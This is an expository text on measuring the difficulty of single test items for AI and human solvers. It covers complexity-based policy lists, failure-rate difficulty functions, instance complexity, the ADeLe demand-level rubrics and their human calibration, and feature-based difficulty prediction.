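If we measure an item's difficulty by counting the steps a fixed algorithm takes to solve it, the result depends on which algorithm we choose. Repeated subtraction reaches zero after two subtractions for both 6/3 and 1252/626, and after one for 13528/13528. Long division may take more steps for 13528/13528 than for 1252/626, because the numbers are longer. People find 13528/13528 easy because they notice that the numbers are equal and answer 1 without dividing. Hernández-Orallo points out that an algorithm can have any number of such shortcuts, and each one changes which items are easy.

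Two algorithms can even rank the same items in opposite orders of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo asks how anyone could say that sorting the letters "gabcdef" is easier than sorting "gdaefcb" without choosing an algorithm. Insertion sort, which moves each letter left past any that come later in the alphabet, makes 11 comparisons for "gabcdef" and 18 for "gdaefcb". A simple version of quicksort, which splits the other letters into those alphabetically before and after the first one, then repeats this on each part, makes 21 comparisons for "gabcdef" and 15 for "gdaefcb".

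Visible features of an item, such as its size or regularity, are also unreliable measures of its difficulty. Both 13528/13528 and 13528 to the power 13528 repeat a number, but the first is easy and the second has a result with about 56,000 digits. Bercovich advises benchmark authors against making an item harder by making it bigger, for instance by adding more images to extract. He also notes that an agent may take 30 minutes because it is struggling with the problem or because it is waiting for a program to compile.

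A more promising idea is to draw programs at random and see how many fail. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, use the term "difficulty function" for the likelihood that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The concept comes from research on systems that run several independently written programs, so that one program's error does less harm. If $\theta(x)$ is the difficulty function, the chance that two randomly drawn programs both fail on a random input is

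$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[\theta(x)]$$

If every input has a failure rate of 0.1, both programs fail on the same input 1% of the time. If every program fails on a tenth of the inputs and none fails on the rest, the average failure rate is still 0.1, but both programs fail on the same input 10% of the time. Programs therefore tend to fail together when some inputs are harder than others, even if their authors never communicate.

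*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows this effect in a real population. The researchers had coding agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, following a specification that 27 human programmers had used in an experiment published in 1986. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed a screening test of 200 cases. They then ran these programs on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

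Most of the overlap came from one mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, which gives each of these inputs a failure rate of at least 0.375. On more than 98% of the inputs, no program failed. (The figure of 18 is a reconstruction from the number of three-program groups that fail under majority voting.)

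These are meaningful difficulties for single inputs, but they describe programs written by particular coding agents. Hernández-Orallo objects that the approach needs a population, which a complexity-based measure was supposed to avoid. He adds that the units don't match. If a task has a difficulty of 8 in log steps, it is unclear what a difficulty of 0.3, measured as a failure rate, means for one of its items.

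Using a population of all possible programs, weighted towards short ones as in the previous section, brings back the original problem for a single item. Among the programs that solve 6/3, most of the weight would belong to short ones that print 2, and these also solve 1252/626. 1252/2 would seem harder than 1252/626, mainly because the answer 626 takes more bits to print than 2.

### The cheapest policy that also suits the rest of the task

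Hernández-Orallo's 2015 proposal still takes the minimum over policies but restricts which policies count. It starts with a loose tolerance for the whole task, finds the simplest acceptable policy, and repeats this as the tolerance tightens. The resulting list runs from simple, crude policies to complex, accurate ones. An item's difficulty is the complexity of the first policy on the list that handles it.

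If $\mu$ is the task and $\epsilon_0$ the changing tolerance, the list is

$$\text{Opt}(\mu) = \Big\{ \underset{\pi \in A_{\epsilon_0}(\mu)}{\arg\min}\ \big[L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu)\big] \;:\; 0 \le \epsilon_0 \le 1 \Big\}$$

and the difficulty of item $x$ is

$$h_\epsilon(x \mid \mu) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{Opt}(\mu)\, \cap\, A_\epsilon(x)} \big[L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is fixed and applies to the single item. It matters when a policy acts partly at random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a policy that judges dot panels by sampling points must choose correctly at least 90% of the time on the item's pair of panels.

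Suppose a task consists of divisions with whole-number answers. Half of the items have the answer 2, a fifth divide a number by itself, and the rest have other answers. The policies and their costs below are invented. When two policies cost the same, the one with the higher score goes on the list.

| Policy | Bits | Average steps | Cost | Share of items solved | Required scores for which it is cheapest |
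|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | up to 0.5 |
| Print 1 if the numbers are equal, otherwise 2 | 20 | 4 | 22 | 0.7 | above 0.5, up to 0.7 |
| Divide | 60 | 64 | 66 | 1 | above 0.7 |

"Print 2" solves both 6/3 and 1252/626, so both have a difficulty of 5. 13528/13528 has a difficulty of 22, and 91/13, whose answer is 7, has a difficulty of 66. The program "print 7" would solve 91/13 with very few resources, but it isn't on the list because "print 2" needs no more resources and solves far more items. In this way, the proposal excludes programs that merely contain one item's answer.

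An agent can still be a program that always prints 7. It would solve 91/13, the hardest item in the example, so a single success at difficulty 66 doesn't show that an agent can divide. The policies on the list also don't have to solve nested sets of items, which is the condition for one ranking to suit every solver. In the dot task, for example, "always left" solves some pairs that the more accurate darkness policy gets wrong.

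### Why rare items are hard

In the example, 13528/13528 is harder than 1252/626 only because fewer items have the answer 1. If half the items divided a number by itself and a fifth had the answer 2, "print 1" would replace "print 2" as the first program in the list. The difficulty of 13528/13528 would then fall to 5, and the difficulty of 6/3 and 1252/626 would rise to 22.

Hernández-Orallo accordingly describes difficulty as a kind of "rareness". An item is easy if its solution also works for many others, and hard if it needs extra instructions that are useful for little else. Suppose one item in 10,000 asks for a division by zero, such as 5/0, and the correct response is "undefined". A policy that can only divide gets this item wrong and still scores 0.9999. The check for a zero divisor enters the list only when the required score is above 0.9999, and if it adds 12 bits, 5/0 has a difficulty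 of about 78. That makes 5/0 the hardest item in the task, although the rule for it is very simple.

A failure rate measures something different, since students who have learned the rule about zero may find 5/0 easier than 91/13. The proposal is more informative about a solver that builds its method from the task alone and has no reason to learn about zero until it can handle nearly everything else.

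When there are many unusual items of one kind, Hernández-Orallo suggests treating them as a separate task. For example, one can split addition into sums of the form 0 + x and all other sums. A task with only the sums 0 + x is simple, because the policy can repeat x. Removing these sums makes the remaining task no easier, and a policy for the remaining task still solves them.

The formula can also make an item easy by accident. At a tolerance of 1, every policy is acceptable, so the list always includes the simplest program in the language. If "print 1" took four bits instead of five, 13528/13528 would have a difficulty of 4, however rare answers of 1 were.

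The dot task has a worse version of this problem. "Always left" and "always right" are equally simple, and each scores 0.5. If both are on the list, one of them solves each pair of panels, so all pairs are equally easy. If only "always left" is on the list, a pair whose answer is "left" has a difficulty of 5, using the previous section's invented figures, while its mirror image has a difficulty of around 70. An evaluator could avoid this by starting the list at a required score above 0.5, which excludes policies that do no better than guessing.

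### Items that no policy on the list handles

Some items have no difficulty under this definition. Suppose a letter-series test includes a, b, b, c, c, and the examiner accepts only c as the next letter 60% of the time and only d the other 40%. A policy gets no information about which answer will be accepted, so the best policies answer c. No policy on the list then solves the item whose accepted answer is d, and its difficulty is undefined. The policy "print d" would solve it but would fail the more common version.

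This can happen only if no policy is perfect on the whole task. Measuring tolerance from the best achievable score instead of from 1 ensures that the list has a strictest policy, but that policy may still fail some items.

### Using the item's own running time

The original formula gives 6/3 and 1252/626 the same difficulty whenever the same policy is the first to solve them, because $S(\pi,\mu)$ is the average number of steps over the whole task. Hernández-Orallo's variant replaces it with $S(\pi,x)$, the number of steps the policy takes on the item itself. Suppose the answers vary so much that dividing is the first policy on the list to solve either item. If the 60-bit division program takes 8 steps on 6/3 and 32 on 1252/626, their difficulties are 63 and 65, while the original formula would give both 66. The variant matches the intuition that 1252/626 is harder, but most of each figure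 is still the length of their shared program.

Letter series show why both parts of the cost can matter. A crude policy that continues only arithmetic progressions solves aaaaaaa but not aacaeag, so the first series is easier even if running time is ignored. A policy that solves nearly all series has the same length for every series, but it has to search for the pattern each time, and the logarithm of the number of search steps is roughly the series' $Kt$. A letter series can have a $Kt$ difficulty of its own because the solver has to find a new rule for each series, whereas a solver who can divide uses the same rule for every division.

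The variant is more sensitive to the choice of algorithm. Hernández-Orallo imagines two division algorithms that are equally short and equally fast on average, but differ on 7674/2558, which one solves very quickly and the other takes much longer to solve. A small difference in how the programming language encodes them may determine which one is on the list. He suggests that averaging over many good policies would be more robust, though more complicated. He doesn't present any of these formulas as definitive.

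### Instance complexity

Computer scientists had tackled the same problem earlier with a different restriction on programs. In *Instance Complexity*, Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991) asked whether single items of a yes-or-no problem can be hard regardless of the algorithm. The obstacle was again the lookup table, since storing the answers to a finite set of items can speed up any algorithm on those items. They therefore count the program's length, and let the program answer "don't know" but never answer wrongly.

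Let $A$ be the set of items with the answer "yes", and let $t$ be a time limit that depends on an item's length. The instance complexity of item $x$ is

$$ic^t(x : A) = \min\{\,|p| \;:\; p \text{ is never wrong about } A,\ \text{always meets the limit } t,\ \text{and decides } x\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. If there is no such program, the instance complexity is infinite.

For example, suppose the question is whether one number divides another exactly. The answer is "yes" for 6/3 and 1252/626, and "no" for 7/2. A program that always answers "yes" doesn't qualify, because it is wrong about 7/2. A program that answers "yes" when the first number is twice the second, and "don't know" otherwise, qualifies and answers both 6/3 and 1252/626. A program that answers "yes" for 6/3 and "don't know" for everything else also qualifies, but it has to contain a description of 6/3 to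 recognise it. An item's instance complexity is therefore never much more than its Kolmogorov complexity, allowing for the time limit.

Hernández-Orallo's proposal excludes a program that solves only one item, because it solves too little of the task. Ko and colleagues allow such a program but count the bits it needs to recognise the item. Their measure requires no distribution of items, because a program can't make up for an error on one item by being right about others. For the same reason, the measure excludes a simple method with rare errors, like the darkness policy for dots.

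Ko and colleagues call an item intrinsically hard if its instance complexity is close to its Kolmogorov complexity, so that no method does much better than storing the answer. Division has only finitely many intrinsically hard items that are long and irregular, because one fast program decides every division item, and no item's instance complexity can exceed that program's length. More generally, Ko and colleagues prove that the instance complexity of a problem's items has a fixed upper limit, for some polynomial time limit, exactly when a polynomial-time program solves the whole problem. They also prove that a problem has infinitely many intrinsically hard items if it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. In *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*, Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan show that almost every item of almost every exponential-time problem has nearly the highest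 possible instance complexity.

Without a time limit, a hard problem doesn't need to have intrinsically hard items. Ko and colleagues conjectured that a problem has infinitely many of them whenever a program can list all its "yes" items but no program can decide every item. Kummer constructed a counterexample in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, in which an item's instance complexity is at most about the logarithm of its Kolmogorov complexity. A program of only about 20 bits, plus a constant, can then decide an item that takes a million bits to describe.

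These theorems concern infinitely many items because instance complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. For a single item, that constant can determine the result, since a language could include a one-bit program that answers "yes" for 1252/626 and "don't know" otherwise. Instance complexity helps to explain what makes a problem hard, but it can't give an examiner the difficulty of one question until someone chooses a language.

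The concept is still in use, and *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) introduces a quantum version. Liu and Mande (2023), in *Instance complexity of Boolean functions*, use the same name for a different concept, which compares the resources an algorithm uses with those used by an optimal algorithm that is given the input in advance.

### What the evaluator has to specify

An item difficulty based on complexity, like the one Hernández-Orallo proposes, is well defined only if the evaluator specifies a task distribution, a policy language, a tolerance and a cost measure. At least one policy on the resulting list must also cover the item.

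- The distribution is part of the task. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, treats two tasks as different if they have the same possible inputs, outputs and scoring rule but different input distributions. In the division example, changing only the distribution moved 13528/13528 from 22 to 5.

- The policy language determines what a policy gets for free. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance, then defines a second version in which the program can use a trained model's weights. A program that answers questions in ordinary English might be enormous on its own but very short if it can call a language model.

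- The tolerance has to cover both the whole task and the single item.

- The cost measure can change the ranking. Wang measures the cost of using an AI system by the tokens (pieces of text) sent and received, and proves that the order of two tasks can reverse when the relative prices change. Suppose one task takes 1,000 tokens sent and 100 received, and another takes 200 and 300. At equal prices, the first costs 1,100 units and the second 500. If received tokens cost ten times as much, the first costs 2,000 and the second 3,200.

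- A policy on the list must handle the item, and the evaluator has to know the list. Finding a better policy can only lower the difficulty of a whole task, but it can raise the difficulty of an item. Suppose someone discovers a division policy with a cost of 20 that solves 75% of the items but fails when the two numbers are equal. It is cheaper and more accurate than the policy with a cost of 22, so it removes that policy from the list. The difficulty of 13528/13528 then rises from 22 to 66.

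## Demand levels set by rubric and calibrated on people: the ADeLe scales

Nobody knows the list of policies that Hernández-Orallo's definition requires for an ordinary exam question, but an evaluator can still judge how demanding the question is by comparing it with written descriptions of easier and harder ones. Teachers grade essays this way, using a *rubric* that describes what work must be like to earn each grade. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply rubrics to benchmark items and call the set of graded items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026.

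ADeLe has 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand an item can make on a solver. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. *Volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so it resembles METR's human times. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example items for each level. An item's grade on a rubric is its *demand level*.

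Psychologists call this kind of scale *criterion-referenced* because each level stands for something a solver must be able to do. A failure rate instead places an item relative to a group's results. For example, if an examiner measures short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers a person can remember, a result of seven means the same thing regardless of how many other people remember seven.

### One item on two scales

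In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she returns.

To grade this item for *mind modelling and social cognition*, a grader considers what the solver has to work out about other people. Sally's belief is false, and the solver has to use that belief instead of the facts to predict what she will do. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4. The item's level for *quantitative reasoning* is 0 because the solver doesn't have to work with numbers or amounts.

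Level 4 seems high for the Sally–Anne test. Most children pass it by about age five, but under the rule of thumb that Zhou and colleagues used to space their levels, only about one person in 1,000 should solve a level-4 item.

The table below shows some of the demand levels for three items in ADeLe. One is about a population, one about somebody called Baron Todd, and one about a 58-year-old man.

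| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention and scan | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Highest of all 18 levels | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The third item is the hardest of the three on the scale for applied science, which includes medicine, and the easiest on the scale for everyday knowledge. An item has several difficulties in ADeLe because solvers can fail it for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability doesn't make up for it.

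This also explains how two solvers can each solve an item that the other fails, as Ben and model M do in the table of made-up results. A solver who knows a lot but reasons poorly will find a hard logic puzzle harder than an obscure historical question, and a solver with the opposite strengths will find the puzzle easier.

Separate scales also show when an examiner has made an item harder without demanding more of the ability it is meant to test. More people will fail an item that requires ten correct simple additions than one that requires a single addition. The longer item has a higher level for Volume but the same level for quantitative reasoning. Answer options make an item easier without reducing the demand on the intended ability. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes a nineteenth measure, *Unguessability*, which a program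 calculates from the number of options. A question with four options gets 75, because a random guess is wrong 75% of the time.

### A language model as the grader

The ADeLe battery has 16,108 items, which Zhou and colleagues took from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Grading every item on all 18 rubrics takes 289,944 grades. The people who tested the rubrics usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 items on one rubric, so grading the whole battery by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o instead. For each grade, GPT-4o received one rubric and one item, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5.

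GPT-4o wasn't given any solver's results on the item, so the levels are a form of complexity-based difficulty. They satisfy the rule from Pelánek and colleagues that a complexity measure should use only the item's description. Unlike a count of operations or Levin's $Kt$ for a fixed language, the levels aren't calculated from a formula, so two careful readers of a rubric may disagree about whether an item is at level 2 or level 3.

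To find out how often this happens, five of the paper's authors graded 50 items for each rubric, with three people grading each item. If their grades differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the index $r_{WG}$, which is 1 if all grades are identical and 0 if they are as scattered as random choices. By convention, 0.7 or more is good. Before the discussions, agreement among the people averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for several other scales. GPT-4o's agreement with the people's final grades averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied sciences.

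An $r_{WG}$ of 0.86 on a six-level scale corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 levels under the usual formula. GPT-4o's grades are close to the human ones, but an individual grade can easily be one level off. The human graders had helped develop the method, so people who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested on the battery. As the grader, it may give an item a high level because it has trouble with that item, so the levels could partly reflect its own weaknesses. The levels predict GPT-4o's successes better than any other model's, but this isn't good evidence of a bias, because two prediction methods that don't use the levels also work best for GPT-4o.

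Agreement between graders doesn't show that the levels are correct. Zhou and colleagues write that the levels have no ground truth and that human graders are not a gold standard. For further support, they check whether the levels predict which items a model will solve.

### Reading a model's abilities from its success curves

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its share of correct answers at each demand level. An item counts towards this curve only if its level on every other scale is no higher. All three items in the table above have level 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population question counts towards that curve. The question about the 58-year-old man is excluded because a model that fails it may lack the medical knowledge rather than the ability to identify relevant information.

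They then fit a logistic curve to the points, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. The model's ability is the level at which it would solve half the items. For Llama-3.1-405B on natural science, the fit uses 3,785 of the 16,108 items and gives an ability of 4.3.

This figure depends less on the choice of items than an average score does. Llama's average score on those natural science items is 62%. If an examiner included 500 copies of each level 5 item, the average would fall below 40%, but the share of correct answers at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability of 4.3. As with METR's time horizons, adding or removing other models doesn't change the ability.

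In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which is how researchers defined capability for the letter series. The area almost equals the level at which success is 50% if the curve is steep and starts near 100%, but the two can differ widely if the curve is flat. For example, if a model's success falls to 50% at level 1 and its log-odds of success drop by 0.5 per level, the area is 1.95. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area partly because it can't be negative, while the 50% level is negative if a weak model's fitted curve is already below 50% at level 0.

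Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 items.

Some abilities are above 5, although no item has a level above 5. Zhou and colleagues got these figures by extending the fitted curve past the data, so the figures depend on the assumption about level 20. This dependence will matter more for stronger models. The December 2024 version of o1 used in the study already solved 84% of the battery. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for items that now get the top grade. Old grades would then stay valid when harder items are added.

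The rubrics can also show what a benchmark tests. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score might not be due to poor logic. In several benchmarks of reasoning about time, the items all have similar, low demand levels, so they can't distinguish a model that is good at such reasoning from one that is excellent.

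### Predicting success on familiar and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor uses an item's 18 levels and its Unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will solve the item. They compared it with two predictors that work from the item's text. One uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained further to make these predictions.

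The table gives each method's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error in brackets is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual share of successes. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones.

| Test items | Demand levels | Embeddings | Further-trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
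| From tasks absent in training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From benchmarks absent in training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank items as well as the language model does, and their predicted chances are more accurate. They are also much cheaper to use once the items have grades. Training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. (A model's average score, which many people use as a forecast, gives every item the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5.)

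The advantage is larger on new benchmarks, where the embeddings do no better than guessing. But the advantage varies greatly between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC is 0.826 with demand levels and 0.740 with the language model. For o1, the two are almost equal, at 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models mainly to a lack of very hard items. If a model solves most items, a predictor has few failures to learn from.

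Measuring abilities accounts for only part of this accuracy. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor with only Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability does fairly well. On existing benchmarks, the familiarity, length and guessability of the items apparently predict a good deal of a model's success.

### From levels to shares of the world's population

For the scales to be comparable, level 3 on one should be about as demanding as level 3 on another. Zhou and colleagues began with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on how many people reach each stage, they estimated that about one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ can solve an item at level $l$. They then used this as a rule of thumb for the other scales, including ones with no equivalent of school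 years.

Romero and colleagues, who include several of ADeLe's authors, set out to check the rule against data on people. Their reference population is everyone alive. If $p$ is the share of the world's population that would solve an item, and each additional level divides this share by a base $B$, the item's level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

The original scales assume $B = 10$. An item that everyone solves is then at level 0, one that 10% solve is at level 1, and one that 1% solve is at level 2. But the paper also gives a second formula, and uses it for the calibration:

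$$L = \log_B\frac{\sqrt{B}}{p} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \log_B p$$

This puts the 1% item at level 2.5. The two formulas differ because a rubric gives only whole numbers, so each level covers a range of success rates. Level 1 covers 10–100%, level 2 covers 1–10%, and level 3 covers 0.1–1%. The first formula counts the tenfold drops in success rate from an item that everybody solves, which is two for the 1% item. The second adds half a level so that the middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, falls on the whole number. The middle of level 2's range is about 3.2%, which the formula places at 2. A success rate of 1% is on the border between levels 2 and 3, so it gets 2.5.

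The rule of one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ fits the same ranges, since it gives the success rate of the easiest items at each level (1% for level 3). Zhou and colleagues also define an item's level by how large a random group must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who solves it, with a group of $10^{l}$ people corresponding to level $l$. If 1% of people can solve the item, the group needs 299 people, which gives a level of about 2.5 as well.

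The half level cancels out of the difference between two items' levels, but it changes their ratio. Zhou and colleagues want a ratio scale, like length, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. An item that 1% solve is twice as hard as one that 10% solve by the first formula (2 against 1), but only 1.67 times as hard by the second (2.5 against 1.5). They also describe doubling the demand as halving the log-odds of success, which conflicts with their definition of ability as the level at which success is 50%. Log-odds are zero at 50%, and halving a positive number never makes it zero, so no model's success would ever fall to 50%.

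### Estimating the world's success rates

Language models estimated the study's world success rates from the results of smaller groups, because nobody has given these items to a random sample of the world's population. The items come from five sources: PISA and TIMSS, which are international tests of schoolchildren; ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests that people take online; UK Biobank, which tested British adults aged 40 to 69; and ReliabilityBench, which has results from 189 residents of the United States and Britain.

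In one PISA item, a formula links the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and the student has to calculate his walking speed. Nineteen per cent of the 15-year-olds in the sample succeeded. The language model receives a prompt with the item, this percentage and a description of the students. It has to estimate what share of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, taking into account factors such as access to education, forgetting after school, age and illness.

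This population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system can reach "human level" more easily when compared with this population than with healthy, educated adults.

Since the true world rates are unknown, they tested the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the younger participants, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. On ICAR, the best model's estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the worst model's by 4.3. Using the subgroup's rate unadjusted gives an average error of 6.8 points, so the models' adjustments reduced the error by about 37% to 56%.

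On TIMSS, the models' estimates had errors of 0.121 to 0.164, compared with 0.129 for the unadjusted rates. The adjustment therefore helped little at best, and with three of the five models it made the estimates worse. It may also have made the ranking of the items less accurate, since the unadjusted rates correlated at 0.83 with the true rates and the models' estimates at only 0.53 to 0.71. However, these correlations may not be averages over the same countries and items.

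The correlation between estimated and actual success rates also varied by country. It was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group with Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates gave almost no information about which items were harder. Romero and colleagues think this shows that the method responds to cultural distance rather than failing at random. It is still a serious weakness when estimating the world's success rate, because most people live outside the English-speaking and Western countries where the method works best.

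Estimating the world's rate from a sample also requires much more extrapolation than estimating a sample's rate from part of it. A subgroup of the main ICAR sample resembles the rest of the sample far more than the sample resembles humanity, since about three quarters of the participants lived in the United States and their average age was 26.

The language models' estimates imply steps of different sizes. For the TIMSS items, DeepSeek v3.1's world rates differ from the students' actual rates by 0.09 on average, and those of the other four models by 0.43 to 0.45. Some gap is expected, because the world's rate should differ from that of schoolchildren. But if all five models rated the same items, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from each of the others' by at least 0.34 on average. If one model estimates that 50% of people would solve an item and another estimates 16%, the item's two levels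 differ by half a point, and no data exist to show which estimate is right.

### The fitted bases

To check whether each level divides the success rate by ten, Romero and colleagues sorted the items by their highest demand. For each scale, they averaged the estimated world difficulty of the items at each annotated level and fitted a straight line to the averages. If the line rises by $m$ per level, each level divides the success rate by a base of $10^m$. A slope of 1 would therefore confirm the rule of thumb. The slope for knowledge was 0.71, which gives a base of about 5.1.

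The last two columns below are calculated from the fitted lines and show the share of people who would solve an item at levels 1 and 3.

| Scale | Base | Success at level 1 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 35% | 0.04% |
| Attention and scan | 17 | 13% | 0.04% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 19% | 8% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 3% | 2% |

Romero and colleagues describe the base for comprehension as about 1, although the fitted value is 1.6. With a base of exactly 1, the same share of people would solve items at every level. With a base of 1.6, the success rate falls by a factor of about 6.6 from level 1 to level 5, whereas the original scale assumes a factor of 10,000.

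They conclude that the items at the top of the comprehension scale are easier than their grades imply, and suggest moving these to lower levels and finding harder ones for levels 4 and 5. The line could also be flatter because GPT-4o often grades items one level too high or too low, which would mix easier and harder items within each level. Or tests for schoolchildren and the general public may contain few texts that are hard to understand. Even so, verbal comprehension was among the least useful inputs for predicting whether AI models succeed in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which is some evidence that the rubric itself distinguishes poorly between hard and easy items.

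The steep bases, by contrast, are uncertain because the logarithm of a success rate becomes very large in magnitude as the rate approaches zero. A few long items therefore shift by two levels depending on whether a language model estimates their success rate at 0.1% or 0.001%. For mind modelling, which had the fewest items at levels 3 and 4, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, with higher levels assigned to easier items.

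Romero and colleagues regard the knowledge scale as well calibrated and see no need to change it. That judgment is generous, because over four levels a base of 5.1 divides the success rate by about 670, whereas a base of 10 would divide it by 10,000. Making the scales comparable also requires changing their starting points, not only the spacing between levels, because according to the table an item at level 1 for spatial reasoning is much harder for people than one at level 1 for Volume.

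Another problem is that each item has 18 demand levels but only one success rate. If an item has its highest level on two scales, the same rate counts towards both. Suppose 10% of people have the knowledge an item requires, 10% can manage the reasoning, and the two are unrelated. Only 1% of people would solve the item. By the second formula, each demand on its own is at level 1.5, but the calibration would treat the item as evidence of level 2.5 on both scales. Items that make only one demand would avoid this, but they are rare.

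### Whether the calibration is circular

Romero and colleagues use people to set the scale and then use the scale to compare AI systems with people. This may look circular, but they compare it to taking the average length of a human foot as the unit of length, which can still be used to measure people's feet and any other object.

The analogy is a good defence of the choice of unit. Choosing the world's population as the reference is a convention, as choosing the metre was, because it doesn't determine the results in advance. Once the scales are fixed, a group of students can still turn out to be above the world average on one and below it on another, and an AI system's level is also an open question.

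But a foot is a useful unit because people can already compare lengths by laying one object against another, and the order they find doesn't depend on the unit. For demand levels, the rubrics have to provide this order, and calibration only sets the spacing. If a rubric's order doesn't match how well people do on the items, as may be the case for comprehension, changing the unit can't fix it.

The study estimates the share of the world's population that would solve each item instead of measuring it directly. One language model grades the item's demands, and others read the same item and estimate this success rate. If the models make the same mistakes about what people find hard, the demand levels and estimated success rates will agree but both be wrong. Each prompt includes the success rate observed in a sample of people, which limits this risk, but the models still have to estimate how much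 the world's population differs from that sample. Testing a few hundred items on people from many countries, including adults who left school early, would show how large the shared mistakes are.

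## Predicting difficulty before anyone attempts the item

The demand levels in ADeLe are one set of item features that can predict which items a solver will fail. Other features are easier to collect, such as the length of a question, the pixels of an image or the number of files changed to repair a program. If such features determined how difficult a population would find an item, an evaluator could skip the testing and save a lot of money. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put the cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, and measuring an item's failure rate requires running many agents.

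### From past results to new items

The usual method starts with items that solvers have already attempted. The evaluator fits a difficulty $b_i$ for each of them, normally with the one-parameter IRT model. She then describes each item by a list of numbers $x_i$, its features, and looks for the weights $w$ and constant $c$ that best reproduce the fitted difficulties:

$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \sum_i \big(b_i - w\cdot x_i - c\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

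The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression with hundreds of features could fit chance patterns in the training items. For a new item with features $x_*$, the predicted difficulty is $w\cdot x_* + c$.

Suppose that, based on past results, a repair that changes one file has a difficulty of −0.5 and each additional file adds 0.5. A new repair that changes four files then has a predicted difficulty of 1, so an agent of ability 2 should succeed 73% of the time. Every other repair that changes four files gets the same prediction, so any differences in their difficulty that the features don't capture become prediction error.

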